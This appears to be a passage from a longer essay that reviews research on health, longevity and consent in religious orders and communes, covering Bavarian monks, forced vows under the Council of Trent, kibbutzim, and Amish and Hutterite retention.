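Religious orders keep unusually good records. A monastery's profession book lists each member's dates of birth, entry, and departure or death. In 1746 the French mathematician Antoine Deparcieux used such records to make the first separate life tables for men and women. Luy (2002), in *Warum Frauen länger leben* ("Why women live longer"), used more than 8,000 records from Bavaria to find out how much of women's longer life expectancy is biological. Monks and nuns live in much the same way, so biology should account for most of any difference in how long they live.

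The table gives life expectancy at age 25. The monastic figures cover 1910–40 and 1955–85, and the national figures cover 1924–26 and 1970–72.

| Group | Earlier period | Later period | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian monks | 42.0 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| German men | 42.7 | 45.7 | 3.0 |
| Bavarian nuns | 42.1 | 51.0 | 8.8 |
| German women | 43.9 | 51.1 | 7.2 |

In the later period, monks could expect to live 4.5 years longer than other men (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 5.3). At the death rates of the time, 82% of monks who were alive at 25 would reach 65, compared with 72% of German men. Nuns had no advantage over other women. In the earlier period, neither monks nor nuns had an advantage, and young nuns had somewhat worse survival than other women. One reason may be that many nuns nursed hospital patients when tuberculosis was a major cause of death, according to *No Socioeconomic Inequalities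 in Mortality among Catholic Monks* (Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy, 2024).

Luy (2003), in *Causes of Male Excess Mortality*, extended the analysis to more than 11,000 monks and nuns from 1890 to 1995. The mortality gap between men and women grew considerably in the German population after the Second World War but hardly changed in the monasteries. Contemplative monks in the Netherlands had higher mortality than other men before the war and lower mortality after it.

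Luy uses the nuns to test other explanations. Some researchers think marriage protects health, and the close company in a monastery might do the same. Luy argues that if this explained the monks' long lives, nuns should also outlive other women, at least slightly.

The same argument applies to choice. The nuns had chosen their vows as freely as the monks, after a novitiate in which their superiors checked that the decision was their own. If choosing a constraint prolonged people's lives by several years, it should have done so for nuns, and for the monks of the earlier period too. Choice could still have helped the nuns if something else, such as exhausting work, cancelled the benefit. But the last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that lay men were the unusual group. They gained only three years, while monks, nuns and lay women all gained between seven and nine.

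### Smoking, work and education

Smoking probably explains much of the lay men's disadvantage. In Austria, women outlived men by 5.2 years on average in 2005–09. Luy (2022), in *Langlebigkeit* ("Longevity"), attributes 1.9 of those years to smoking, 1.1 to biology, and the rest to other differences in how men live and work. Nobody recorded how much the Bavarian monks smoked. Luy thought smoking was probably more common in men's monasteries than in convents, so the monks may not have smoked especially little.

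Monks' work is also safer, as they are often librarians, cooks or gardeners, but not roofers or miners. They don't have to worry about money, and other people look after them when they are ill. In *Why monks outlive other men*, a news report from July 2026, Petrík adds that people who live so closely together usually notice sooner when someone's health is declining.

Monks who would have had the hardest lives outside gain most from the monastery, as we would expect if these conditions are the reason. Men with little education generally die considerably younger than graduates, but Luy reports that monks had the same mortality as highly educated lay men, whether or not they had higher education themselves. Highly educated nuns lived about as long as highly educated lay women, but less-educated nuns fared worse than lay women with similar schooling. Luy suggests that this is because all the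 nuns had jobs, many of them draining, such as hospital shift work, while many lay women had no job.

An effect of choice would have to vary oddly between groups to produce this pattern. Educated men and women who chose the religious life did not live longer as a result, and less-educated women seem to have lived shorter lives.

Schmitz and her colleagues found the same equality among monks over a much longer period. They compared "padres", who had theology degrees and often held leading positions, with "brothers", who had less education and typically did humbler work. Among 2,421 monks born between 1840 and 1959, they found no statistically significant difference in survival in any generation. The oldest generation included only 58 monks, too few to detect any but a very large difference. But the generation born from 1900 to 1919 included 890 monks, among whom the brothers died at an average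 age of 75.1 and the padres at 74.1.

The brothers presumably had less influence than the padres over how the monastery ran, so this is also indirect evidence about voice. Having less voice does not seem to shorten men's lives when they are equally well housed, fed and cared for, though it might still have made the brothers less happy.

### How far selection could explain the monks' advantage

Monasteries examine candidates' health before admitting them, and in some periods they turned away people with even mild illnesses. This must make young monks healthier than other young men. But Luy's monks still had a 2.4-year advantage in life expectancy at 60, and a medical examination in a man's twenties poorly predicts whether he will die at 65 or 80. Convents also examined their candidates, but their nuns had no survival advantage.

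Selection by temperament is harder to dismiss. A man disciplined enough to live under a strict rule might have drunk little and seen his doctor regularly wherever he lived. Schmitz and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. They cite surveys in Austria and Germany that found no sign of strong selection in members' psychological characteristics, family background or childhood, but the surveys could question only people who had stayed. They also cite an earlier finding that monks died of accidents, suicide and other external causes about as often as other men. If monasteries attracted exceptionally cautious or stable men, we would expect fewer of these deaths. The comparison is rough because such deaths are rare.

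Departures could also distort the results. Researchers count a man who leaves as a member until the day he goes, then stop following him. This is correct if leavers have the same risk of dying as the monks who stay. If men in poor health were more likely to leave, researchers would miss their deaths and the monastery would look healthier than it was.

Omitting the leavers causes an error in the opposite direction. A man who enters at 25 and leaves at 40 has survived fifteen years in the monastery, and those years belong in the calculation. One of the men's monasteries had no information about former members, so Luy slightly underestimated how well monks survived.

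None of this could explain why monks gained an advantage only in the later period, unless selection also became much stronger. A change in how lay men lived is a more plausible explanation.

### A long life is not necessarily a pleasant one

From 2012, Luy and others also asked monks and nuns about their health. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports that 1,158 members of 16 orders, all aged 50 or over, replied to the first survey, a response rate of 68.8%. Luy's team expected people who live longer to spend more years with illnesses that seldom kill, such as arthritis. In CORDIS's *Women get sicker but men die quicker disproved*, Luy explained that monks should therefore live longer than other men but also spend more years in ill health. The results supported this hypothesis. Life expectancy is therefore a poor measure of how well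 monks live, although their extra years are still worth having.

There are fewer surveys of wellbeing among members of religious orders than studies of their mortality. The review *Occupational Stress and Catholic Priests* includes a survey by Leslie Francis and Giuseppe Crea of 155 priests in Italy, 44% of whom belonged to religious orders. Of the priests, 83% felt that their ministry gave real meaning and purpose to their lives, but 28% reported daily fatigue and irritation, and 23% lacked personal support in their work.

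The same man could easily belong to both the 83% and the 28%, since a priest can be sure that his work is worthwhile and still be worn out by it. The sample is also unusual, because Francis and Crea recruited priests who were attending programmes on psychology and spirituality, which may attract people who are struggling as well as people interested in self-improvement. More than half were diocesan priests, who usually don't live in a community, so the results may overstate or understate how lonely monks are.

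Cecília Kasanová, a Dominican nun in Rome, told Petrík that religious life is not necessarily "an easy and peaceful life". She added that some famously long-lived monks and nuns had been through war, persecution or prison.

### Thirty years of blood pressure in Umbria

Nuns in central Italy seem to have gained more from convent life than the Bavarians did. In *Blood Pressure Trend and Cardiovascular Events in Nuns in a Secluded Order*, Timio, Lippi and colleagues followed 144 nuns in six Umbrian convents and 138 lay women from the same region for thirty years. At the start, the two groups were similar in age, weight, blood pressure, salt excretion and family history of high blood pressure. None of the women smoked or took the contraceptive pill.

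Blood pressure usually rises with age in industrialised countries. In *Blood Pressure in Nuns in a Secluded Order*, Timio, Verdecchia and colleagues report that after twenty years, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) had risen clearly in the lay women but not detectably in the nuns. By the end of the study, the groups differed by more than 30 points in systolic pressure and more than 15 in diastolic. A single blood-pressure drug typically lowers systolic pressure by around 10 points. The lay women also had significantly more heart attacks, strokes and similar events, both fatal and non-fatal.

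Timio and his co-authors attribute much of this to the nuns' peaceful way of life. The groups were matched at the start, and the difference appeared only after the nuns had been living in seclusion, which makes this explanation more convincing than it would be in a study that measured everyone once. But the groups may have diverged in other ways too. Lay women's diets probably changed more over those decades, and many would have had children. Women drawn to silence may also be calmer by temperament, which might affect their blood pressure only in middle age.

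The Umbrian nuns lived in silence and isolation, while many of the Bavarian nuns were nurses and teachers. Both groups had chosen their vows, so choice can't explain why one seems to have benefited and the other didn't. The hours a woman spends on a hospital ward are a more likely explanation. The comparison is loose, since the Umbrian study measured blood pressure and cardiovascular disease, while Luy measured deaths from all causes.

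A woman forced into one of the Umbrian convents by her family would benefit as much as the other nuns if the quiet days and the food protected them, but she might spend thirty years angry if the others were calm because they wanted to be there.

### Autobiographies of young nuns

The Nun Study began in the United States in 1986 as research on ageing and Alzheimer's disease. For one of its papers, *Positive Emotions in Early Life and Longevity* (2001), Deborah Danner, David Snowdon and Wallace Friesen counted the expressions of positive emotion, such as happiness, gratitude and hope, in short autobiographies that 180 nuns had written at an average age of 22. They compared these counts with how long the nuns lived. The risk of dying in old age was about two and a half times as high for the quarter of nuns who expressed the least positive emotion as for the quarter who expressed the most.

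The study compares nuns only with one another, so it can't show whether entering a convent improves health, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that it does. The nuns had similar food, housing, work and medical care for most of their lives, so the study is unusually well suited to measuring the effect of early emotional outlook.

The result suggests that a difference already present at 22 can still predict who is alive at 85. Nuns could therefore outlive other women simply because convents attracted or kept cheerful women, which is a reason for caution when comparing convents with the outside world.

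A high score could reflect enthusiasm for the vocation as well as a sunny disposition, because the nuns wrote their autobiographies around the time they took their vows, and some of the happiest passages are about looking forward to becoming a nun. Self-determination theory would predict that enthusiastic nuns would do better. Danner and her colleagues couldn't separate enthusiasm from temperament, which would require something the same women wrote before they thought of joining, such as a school essay or a diary. They also couldn't be sure that the nuns wrote frankly, because the nuns' superiors had asked for the autobiographies.

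### Satisfaction in modern communes

Members of *intentional communities*, where people choose to live together for a shared purpose, are very satisfied with their lives. The biologist Bjørn Grinde and three colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 people in 174 of these communities, mostly in the United States, for *Quality of Life in Intentional Communities* (2018). *Happiness in Communal Life* (Grinde, 2016), an earlier account written for the communities themselves, gives an average life satisfaction of 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Grinde describes this as well above the typical North American score and equal to the best results from any population.

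The best predictor of a member's satisfaction was having found a meaning in life. Members who were still searching for one were considerably less happy. Social support, taking part in the community and feeling at one with it also mattered a lot. A deflationist would expect these benefits. Grinde didn't compare members who had freely decided to join with those who had moved in reluctantly, for instance because a partner wanted to.

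Grinde acknowledges that happier people may be more likely to join communities and to answer questionnaires about them. The respondents were well educated, and more emotionally stable, agreeable and conscientious than the American norm. The recruitment probably added to this bias. In Schaub's *Are People Happier Living in Community?*, an officer of the communities' own federation invited members to take part in research on how far communal life had improved their quality of life, so readers could tell which answer would please the federation. The survey also entered respondents in a lottery whose prizes, $6,000 in all, went to the winners' communities, which gave members who liked where they lived the most reason to reply. On average, only about six people per community replied.

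Grinde's best evidence that communities make people happier is that members thought so. When asked how their lives had changed since joining, their answers averaged 6.1 out of 7. This avoids comparing members with different people. But they had been members for ten years on average, and few people can accurately remember how satisfied they were ten years ago. Those whose lives had got worse had often left before they could be asked. Effort justification could also lead people who gave up a lot to join to remember their old lives as worse than they were.

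Members who had been in their community longer were more emotionally stable and conscientious. Communal life may gradually make people calmer and more reliable, or volatile and unreliable members may leave, either by choice or because their housemates ask them to.

Many of the respondents had also given up very little. The communities ranged from religious groups and ecovillages to cohousing, in which residents typically own private homes and share a kitchen, a garden and some meals. These residents can skip the meals or sell their homes if they dislike the rules, so their contentment is evidence about the effects of good neighbours more than about the effects of constraint.

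### Religious and secular kibbutzim

Kibbutzim are collective settlements in Israel. For much of the twentieth century their members owned almost nothing individually, worked where the kibbutz needed them and received equal shares whatever their job. Most kibbutzim were secular, but the religious minority had very similar economic and social arrangements.

In *Does Religious Observance Promote Health?* (1996), Jeremy Kark and colleagues used this similarity to isolate the effect of religion. They compared deaths from 1970 to 1985 in 11 religious kibbutzim and 11 secular ones nearby. After they adjusted for age and other differences, members of the secular kibbutzim were almost twice as likely to die over the period. The difference appeared in all the main causes of death.

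Both groups had companions, secure housing and a common purpose, so a lack of these can't explain why the secular members died younger. The secular members had probably chosen kibbutz life just as freely, too. Religious belief or the habits that go with it could explain the difference. Religious members may have smoked less, and the sabbath gave them a weekly day of rest with their families. Selection may also have played a part, since members of a religious kibbutz who lose their faith have an extra reason to leave, but it would take a great deal of selection to halve the death rate.

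The result complicates the comparison of monks with lay men, because the two groups differ in religion as well as in other ways. But religion can't explain the whole pattern in Bavaria, since nuns were as devout as monks and did not outlive other women.

### Costly rules and lasting communes

Many historians and economists judge communes by how long they last, which is easier to measure than their members' wellbeing but different from it. A commune can last for a century because people who hate it can't afford to leave, and another might break up after six happy years because its members have started families and want more room.

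The theory of *costly signalling* explains how strict rules can help a group survive. Communes share what they produce, so they attract people who want to eat without working. These people are hard to tell from committed members at first, because anyone can promise to work hard. A strict rule can separate the two groups if the burden of following it outweighs the benefits of membership for the uncommitted but not for the committed.

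Suppose that membership of a commune where everyone works is worth 10 points. The commune requires members to give up alcohol, wear plain clothes and attend two hours of prayer a day. Following these rules takes 4 points away from a believer, who finds some value in them, and 12 from a freeloader. The believer gains 6 points by joining, while the freeloader would lose 2, so he stays away. If the commune dropped the rules, freeloaders would join too, and the value of membership might fall to 5. Believers would then be better off with the rules, even though they dislike parts of them, because they gain 6 points with them and only 5 without.

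The rule could also be too harsh for believers' own good. If it took 7 points from them, they would still join, since they would gain 3. The commune would still keep out freeloaders and might last for generations. But its members would be worse off than in the lax commune, where they would get 5.

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested the theory on 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. They counted each commune's costly requirements, such as celibacy, giving up possessions, and restrictions on food, dress and contact with outsiders. Religious communes had more than twice as many requirements as secular ones and generally lasted longer. Religious communes with more requirements also outlasted those with fewer, but the number of requirements made no clear difference among secular communes.

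Signalling alone doesn't explain why sacrifices failed to help secular communes, since giving up meat should screen out freeloaders whether the reason is socialist or religious. One possible explanation is that religious members thought their sacrifices had a value that no experience could disprove, while members of a secular commune could ask whether a rule was working, and drop it or leave if it wasn't. In self-determination theory's terms, religious communes may have been better at getting members to accept the rules as their own.

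The direction of cause is also uncertain. A commune that lasts eighty years has time to accumulate rules, and a popular one can demand more from people who want to join. Historians probably also know more about the rules of long-lived communes, because those communes left more documents.

Costly signalling gives choice a role that the studies of health leave out, because a sacrifice shows commitment only if the person could have refused it. Monks learn something about a man's commitment when he knocks at the monastery door for five days and then gives away everything he owns, whereas an army that shaves every conscript's head doesn't learn which of them it can trust. A chosen constraint could therefore give people more reliable companions than the same constraint imposed on everyone.

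That benefit, however, comes from other people's choices. An unwilling man among proven believers would therefore share it, though he might well be the one member they couldn't trust.

### Who leaves a kibbutz

Equal sharing also gives the members with the most education and skills the most to gain by leaving, because they could earn more outside and keep it. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), the economist Ran Abramitzky reports that these members were more likely to leave kibbutzim. People who expected to earn little outside also had more reason to join, so kibbutzim tried to screen applicants.

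Shared property helped communes keep their skilled members. Imagine a kibbutz whose members earn 100 each on average, while an engineer among them earns 130. The kibbutz also owns land and factories that bring in 40 per member, so everyone receives 140. Members who leave can't take a share of the property, so the engineer would have only 130 outside and is better off staying. If she could take her share, she would have 170 and a strong reason to leave.

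The arrangement depends on the kibbutz staying rich. If the property brought in only 20 per member, everyone would get 120 and the engineer would gain by leaving. Her departure would lower the average for the rest and give the next most productive member a reason to follow. Something similar happened after a financial crisis in the 1980s left many kibbutzim deep in debt. Abramitzky found that poorer kibbutzim lost more members, and that they moved further from equal sharing when most kibbutzim began to pay members according to their work. Kibbutzim with stronger ideological commitment were more likely to keep equal sharing.

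It can be reasonable to agree to this in advance. A young person who doesn't know whether she will become an engineer or fall ill may want an arrangement that supports her in either case, and it can work only if those who turn out to be lucky don't all withdraw. Common ownership was therefore partly a precommitment for the founders. But once she knows she is an engineer, the insurance is worth less to her, and the rule that she can't take her share if she leaves keeps her there whether or not she still believes in equality.

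A low rate of departure is therefore weak evidence that members are content, especially in a rich community. The people who leave are also not always the unhappiest. They may well be in a monastery, so counting only the monks who remain could make monastic life look better than it is. But many of those who left kibbutzim had good prospects elsewhere and may have been healthier and more satisfied than those who stayed, in which case their departure would make kibbutz life look worse than it was.

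## Members who never chose, and members who want to leave

Willing and unwilling people have often lived in the same monastery, under the same abbot and timetable. Comparing them avoids many of the institutional differences that make monks hard to compare with prisoners. Children who grow up in a strict community are also useful to study, because they live by rules that somebody else chose. The evidence, mainly from court files, church directories and interviews, is uneven. A monk who wanted to leave had a reason to put his story on record, while one who settled down usually had none.

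### Parents who gave their children to monasteries

Benedict's rule let parents hand over a young son for life, and for centuries many did. De Jong, in *In Samuel's image*, describes early medieval communities full of monks and nuns who had arrived as children and spent almost their entire lives inside. De Jong argues that the parents were making a sacrifice to God, irrevocable like other sacrifices, rather than getting rid of children they couldn't feed. In her account, their model was the biblical Hannah, who gave her son Samuel to the Temple.

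Church law upheld the parents' decision. In 633 a council of Spanish bishops at Toledo ruled that a father's dedication of his child to monastic life was as binding as a person's own vow. In 829 Gottschalk, a Saxon whose family had given him to the monastery of Fulda, told a synod at Mainz that he had become a monk against his will, and the bishops released him. His abbot appealed to the emperor and wrote a treatise defending the practice of giving children to monasteries. Gottschalk remained a monk in the end, though not at Fulda.

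Other children who arrived this way grew up to write warmly about monastic life. Bede, the English historian, entered a monastery at seven and recalled that he had always delighted in learning, teaching and writing. Orderic Vitalis was ten when his father sent him from England to an abbey in Normandy, where he couldn't understand the language. More than fifty years later he remembered that he and his father had wept, but he thanked God for his life there.

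Unlike most monks, Bede and Orderic were distinguished scholars, but they are still evidence that a person can do well under a lifelong constraint he never agreed to. A boy of seven has no adult plans to give up, and by the time he is old enough to want something else, the monastery has formed most of his tastes. This may make early entry less painful than entry at sixteen. It also makes the contentment of someone like Orderic harder to interpret, since he knew little of the life he might have had. Admitting children became increasingly controversial from the twelfth century, when new orders such as the Cistercians refused to do it.

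### Forced vows and the Council of Trent

Adolescents are harder to place in a monastery than small children, because they can refuse. *By Force and Fear* (Schutte 2011) uses Vatican records to study families who overcame that resistance and the victims who later tried to escape. From the sixteenth century, Catholic families across Europe increasingly left their wealth to a single heir. Future monks and nuns had to sign away any claim to family property, so parents could protect the heir's share by sending his brothers and sisters into religious orders. Other parents wanted a permanent place for an illegitimate child. *Forced Monachization* (Schutte) quotes a witness who remembered a Venetian nobleman wanting his son "tied down" before he died.

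The pressure often began years before the vows. Parents gave the chosen child worse clothes and harsher treatment than their other children. As the date approached, they might ban the child from the dinner table, allow only bread and water, or lock the bedroom door. If that failed, they threatened to kill the child or never show the child affection again. Many fathers also threatened to sell their sons to the army or ship them to the Indies unless they entered a monastery, and almost all of these boys chose the monastery. This was a real decision, and probably a sensible one, since common soldiers and sailors often died young. But monastic life was still an imposed constraint, because neither alternative was tolerable.

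Catholic bishops had tried to prevent such cases in 1563. The Council of Trent's *Session 25* allowed novices to take vows only if they were at least sixteen and had completed a year's trial, and it barred monasteries from taking a novice's property before the vows. A novice whose convent already held her money would have found it much harder to go home.

The Council of Trent's *The Twenty-Fifth Session* gives girls further protection. The bishop or his deputy had to question each girl before she entered and again before her vows, to find out whether anyone had compelled or enticed her and whether she knew what she was doing. The head of the convent had to give him a month's notice or face suspension. The council also pronounced anathema, the Church's gravest condemnation, on anyone who forced a woman into a convent or knowingly took part in the ceremony. Houses for repentant prostitutes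 were an exception. The council did not require such interviews for boys, although Schutte's evidence suggests that many needed one.

The interview could protect a girl who was willing to tell the bishop that her father had threatened her, but she would then have to go home to her father. A girl who had already given in at home had good reason to give the bishop the answer her family wanted, and he had little way to tell her consent from that of a girl who wanted to be a nun.

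The council's remedy for vows already taken had a similar weakness. The victim could ask a superior and the bishop to annul the vows, but only within five years, and had to stay in the monastery in the meantime. A monk who took off his habit beforehand lost the right to a hearing, and his superiors could bring him back and punish him as an apostate. The relatives who had used force were usually still alive during those five years, and few victims dared to provoke them. Many victims had never heard of the procedure.

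Secular courts did not always help either. Marguerite Delamarre's family had placed her in a convent near Paris because her mother had conceived her in an affair. She sued for release in her early forties, but in 1758 the Parlement of Paris sent her back to the convent.

### Arcangela Tarabotti's two convents

Arcangela Tarabotti (1604–1652) wrote the best-known protest by a forced nun. Her family put her in the Venetian convent of Sant'Anna as a girl, and she stayed there until she died. In *Paternal Tyranny* she accused fathers of sacrificing their daughters for money, and the Venetian state of tolerating this because it suited the ruling families. The book was published after she died, and the Church soon banned it.

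Tarabotti wrote one book about the convent as a hell for women whose families had forced them into it, and another praising it as a paradise for women who had chosen it. She had lived among both kinds of nun for decades, so she was well placed to compare them. She did not want to abolish convents. In the two books, she comes close to saying directly that consent changes how the same building and the same rule affect a person.

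But Tarabotti was writing polemic, and a sharp contrast suited her argument. Including women with milder feelings, such as a reluctant nun who had made good friends, would have weakened it. Schutte describes more varied responses among women confined against their will. Some got used to the life, while others put up with it in silence or resisted. Tarabotti herself learned to write in the convent, without a teacher, and became a published author, which few Venetian women of her time managed. She could still be right that her father had wronged her, even if marriage would have suited her no better.

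### The petitions to annul vows

By the early seventeenth century, people who had missed the five-year deadline could petition the pope. Schutte found 978 such petitions from 1669 to 1793, most of which claimed that force and fear had made the vows involuntary. Men submitted 807 of the 978 (82.5%), although nuns probably outnumbered monks almost everywhere.

The committee of cardinals that handled most petitions decided slightly more than half of these cases, and it ruled for the petitioner in about 40% of those it decided. That comes to roughly 200 people in 125 years. Some then had to go back to the cardinals because their bishop refused to issue the final decree.

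Men were not necessarily more likely than women to be in a monastery against their will, but they found it easier to learn about the procedure, contact lawyers and raise the money for a case that could last years. They also had more to gain, because most were ordained priests and a man who won his case at forty-five could work in a parish. A woman of that age could not expect to marry or have children, and if her relatives took her in at all, they might treat her much like a servant.

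Women succeeded in 70.8% of decided cases, almost twice the rate for men. The cardinals may have found it easier to believe that a family had coerced a daughter than a son. Women also faced more obstacles and worse prospects outside, so they probably seldom petitioned without a very strong case.

The petitions are better evidence about how people entered than about how they lived afterwards. A monk who had joined willingly and come to regret it had no grounds for annulment, so he had a strong incentive to exaggerate his father's violence. But according to the chapter *Witnesses to Forced Monachization* (2011), the cardinals also considered testimony from friends, neighbours, servants, nuns and relatives who had not pressured the petitioner to enter. A former servant could remember whether a boy's parents had locked him in his room, but she would have known much less about how he felt during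 thirty years in a friary.

The petitions also don't include anyone who was forced to enter and came to like the life, or at least preferred it to starting again at fifty. We can't tell from them whether such people were rare or made up most of the forced members. We also can't tell how common force was, since Catholic Europe had several hundred thousand monks and nuns at any one time in the eighteenth century and the cardinals received fewer than eight petitions a year. Forced entry was certainly older than Schutte's records. Stasiuk, who studied papal registers for Central Europe from 1431 to 1503, concluded that relatives and authorities widely violated the principle that vows should be consensual.

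Researchers could learn more from these files by combining them with the profession books that Luy used to measure how long monks lived. They could compare each petitioner's lifespan with those of monks who took their vows in the same house at about the same time. They would need to count only the years after the petition, because someone who waits until his father is dead and petitions at forty-five has already survived to that age. Counting his earlier years would make forced vows appear to lengthen life. Even then, the comparison would cover only forced members who were unhappy enough to go to court.

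### Growing up Amish

The Amish, like the Hutterites, are Anabaptists and baptise only people old enough to decide for themselves. They limit their use of technology and live apart from wider society in many ways, but they own property privately. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish live in North America and that at least 85% of children join the church as young adults.

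According to *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002), someone who never joins the church gives up the life they grew up with and gets less company and support from their family. Someone who joins and then leaves faces excommunication and shunning, which often cut off contact completely. Amish teenagers therefore have a few years in which they would lose less by leaving, much like the 30 days that Finland gives its female volunteers. The teenagers have also had their whole childhood to find out what they would be agreeing to.

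Greksa and Korbin used a 1993 church directory to count the adult children who had left the Amish in one Ohio settlement, whether before or after baptism.

| Year of birth | Men who left | Women who left |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–37 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–47 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–57 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–67 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The youngest group were only 25 to 35 at the time, so a few more may have left since, but most people who leave do so early. The true figures could be somewhat lower because Greksa and Korbin counted people of uncertain status as having left.

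Departures fell while contact with outsiders grew. Between 1973 and 1993, the proportion of male heads of household who farmed dropped from 31.1% to 16.8%, and more men took jobs in factories and construction. If young people stayed only because they knew nothing else, we would expect more of them to have left as these changes took place. Wage work may have made it easier to stay. A farmer needs 40 to 60 acres, while a factory worker needs only enough grazing for the family's horses.

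Amish adults who dislike the local rules can also move to a settlement with stricter or looser ones. Between 14% and 20% of the adult children in the three older groups were living in another settlement. Families in which a child had left the church were about twice as likely as other families to have a child who had moved (46.6% against 21.7%), and Greksa and Korbin suggest that dissatisfaction may explain both. Moving lets people change the rules they live under without losing their faith or being shunned, so some who would otherwise have left the church may have moved instead.

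Leaving altogether is harder, partly because of decisions adults make for children long before baptism. A teenager may be free to refuse baptism and still have few good alternatives. Amish children usually leave school at about 14, and the US Supreme Court upheld their parents' right to take them out in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the court had considered the parents' wishes without asking most of the children what they wanted. In Choy's economic model, limits on schooling and technology serve to lower what children can earn, so that those who stay spend less time on paid work and more on caring for their parents. Parents in the model also disinherit children who leave.

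### People who choose to become Amish

Outsiders may join the Amish, but hardly any do. In an interview with Penn State, the demographer Cory Anderson said that a study of some 263,000 Amish people had found only 154 converts over the past 70 or 80 years. Many of the converts later left, according to Amish America's *Study*.

These converts chose the constraint about as freely as anyone can. They grew up with cars and electricity and gave them up as adults, usually after learning a German dialect. Dissonance theory would predict that people who sacrificed so much would be especially attached to the result. If choice were the main reason Amish life suits people, converts should stay at least as often as people born to it. Many left, which suggests that relatives, language and childhood habits do more to keep people Amish than having chosen the life. The evidence is loose, because "many" is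 not a rate and someone willing to change their whole life once may be more willing than most to do it again.

The small number of converts also limits what we can conclude from the 85% figure. It is good evidence that most people raised Amish find the life acceptable, but no evidence that most other people would, or that those who stayed would have chosen it if they had grown up elsewhere.

### Hutterite baptism

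Young Hutterites make a similar decision with even less of their own to fall back on. Tittel (2026) visited Wolf Creek, a colony in South Dakota, and described its customs. Members are typically baptised between 18 and 25, and they can't marry before baptism. School ends after eighth grade, at around 14. The colony owns everything and supports its members from birth to death.

The marriage rule makes it hard to know what a baptised member has agreed to. Someone who wants to marry a person from a Hutterite colony has to accept the colony's beliefs, its common ownership and its elders' authority all at once. A couple in their early twenties might care a lot about the marriage but have given little thought to the rest.

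About 98% of Hutterites stayed into the 1970s, according to research cited in Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. The rate is lower now but still high. The Canadian Encyclopedia reports that some young people have always left, and that most of them used to come back. Those who returned had seen life outside, so they knew more about what they were choosing than people who never left. But some may have come back because they had no money and only eight years of schooling.

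Nine young people who left their colonies together are among the Hutterites' most public critics. One of them told the Milwaukee radio station WUWM (2016) that children don't realise how restrictive the life is, but that as adults all nine had come to find it restrictive without telling one another. Women worked only in the house and garden and could not get driving licences. She learned only after leaving that most families eat together.

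Hutterites disputed the group's story in *The Nine*, an article on their website. It denies, for instance, that colonies teach that people who leave will go to hell. The nine had written a book and ran a ministry, so they had reasons to emphasize the contrast, and the Hutterites had a reputation to defend. The point about family meals does not depend on who is right about doctrine, and is a small example of how people can accept a rule because they have never seen the alternative.

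### Infants who slept away from their parents

Many Israeli kibbutzim used to have children sleep together in a children's house instead of at home. In *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994) studied how this affected the bond between infants and their mothers. They compared 23 infants who slept communally with 25 who slept at home. All were 14 to 22 months old and spent about nine hours a day, six days a week, in a kibbutz infants' house.

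The researchers used a standard test called the Strange Situation, in which the mother leaves the infant in an unfamiliar place for up to three minutes, comes back, and later leaves again. A securely attached infant may be upset but calms down when she returns. An infant with an ambivalent attachment wants to be close to her but also pushes her away.

Of the infants who slept at home, 80% were securely attached, compared with 48% of those who slept communally. The insecure infants in both groups were ambivalent. Sagi and colleagues think nighttime care caused the difference. A different watchwoman came each week, so an infant who woke up crying found neither its mother nor anyone it knew well.

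The two groups were similar in temperament, quality of daytime care and how their mothers played with them. But the researchers could not randomly assign infants to sleeping arrangements, and kibbutzim that had already moved their children home may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as wealth. With so few infants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 58 percentage points.

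None of the infants had consented, so consent can't explain the gap between the groups. The study is more useful as evidence about the rule itself. Growing up with a constraint evidently doesn't make it harmless, since the rule seems to have harmed some children who had never known anything else.

The parents had a say. Every kibbutz in the communal group voted to change the arrangement between eight months and two years after the study, and many had waited that long mainly because they couldn't afford to enlarge the family homes. So people who have a say can protect those who don't, if they care about them and notice the problem.

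The effects of communal sleeping on attachment may not last. Sharabany, Mayseless and colleagues (2001), in *Ecology, childhood experiences, and adult attachment styles of women in the kibbutz*, surveyed 152 mothers who had grown up in kibbutzim, some sleeping communally and some at home. The groups reported equally secure attachment as adults, although the women viewed communal sleeping negatively. But the sample probably missed women who had disliked kibbutz life enough to leave. Sidi (2020) also describes earlier findings on emotional difficulties as inconsistent.

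### When a member's consent lapses

Some members enter freely and later change their minds. In a 2017 speech quoted in *Fidelity and perseverance* (2023), Pope Francis called the number of people leaving Catholic religious orders a "hemorrhage". He said that some leave because they realise, after serious thought, that they never had a vocation, while others have a vocation but stop being faithful to it, often only a few years after taking perpetual vows.

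On this account, the first group made a mistake when they entered, and the second group stopped endorsing their commitment. The two groups are hard to tell apart in practice. A woman who leaves at forty may find it easier to believe that she was never meant to be a nun than that she broke a promise to God, while her superiors may prefer to believe that she broke it. People also leave surprisingly soon after such a long trial, though no trial can include being bound for life.

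For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, who had been a nun herself, interviewed 185 people who had given up an important role, including former nuns, doctors and police officers. Leaving was usually gradual. It began with private doubts, which friends could strengthen by taking them seriously or weaken by explaining them away. People then considered alternatives and imagined themselves in them. Eventually some event, sometimes a minor one, led them to decide and tell others. Afterwards many felt for a time that they belonged nowhere, and former nuns had to learn how to dress, make small talk and date in their thirties or forties.

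During this process, a nun may still live by vows she no longer endorses, and a survey would count her as a voluntary member. Ebaugh interviewed people who had left, so her method can't show how many nuns are in this position. Nuns who had the same doubts but talked themselves out of them, or kept them for life, would not appear in her book.

In an earlier study of American convents, Ebaugh found that orders with more highly educated members tended to lose more members. As in the kibbutzim, the people with the best prospects outside were the most likely to leave, and they were not necessarily the unhappiest.

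There is much less evidence on how former members fare. Anderson notes that people who leave the Amish tend to stay close to Amish communities, which suggests that many want different rules more than a different social world. Interviews are a poor guide because the former members who volunteer are likely to include the angriest and the most successful, and those who quietly went back to ordinary jobs are easy to miss.

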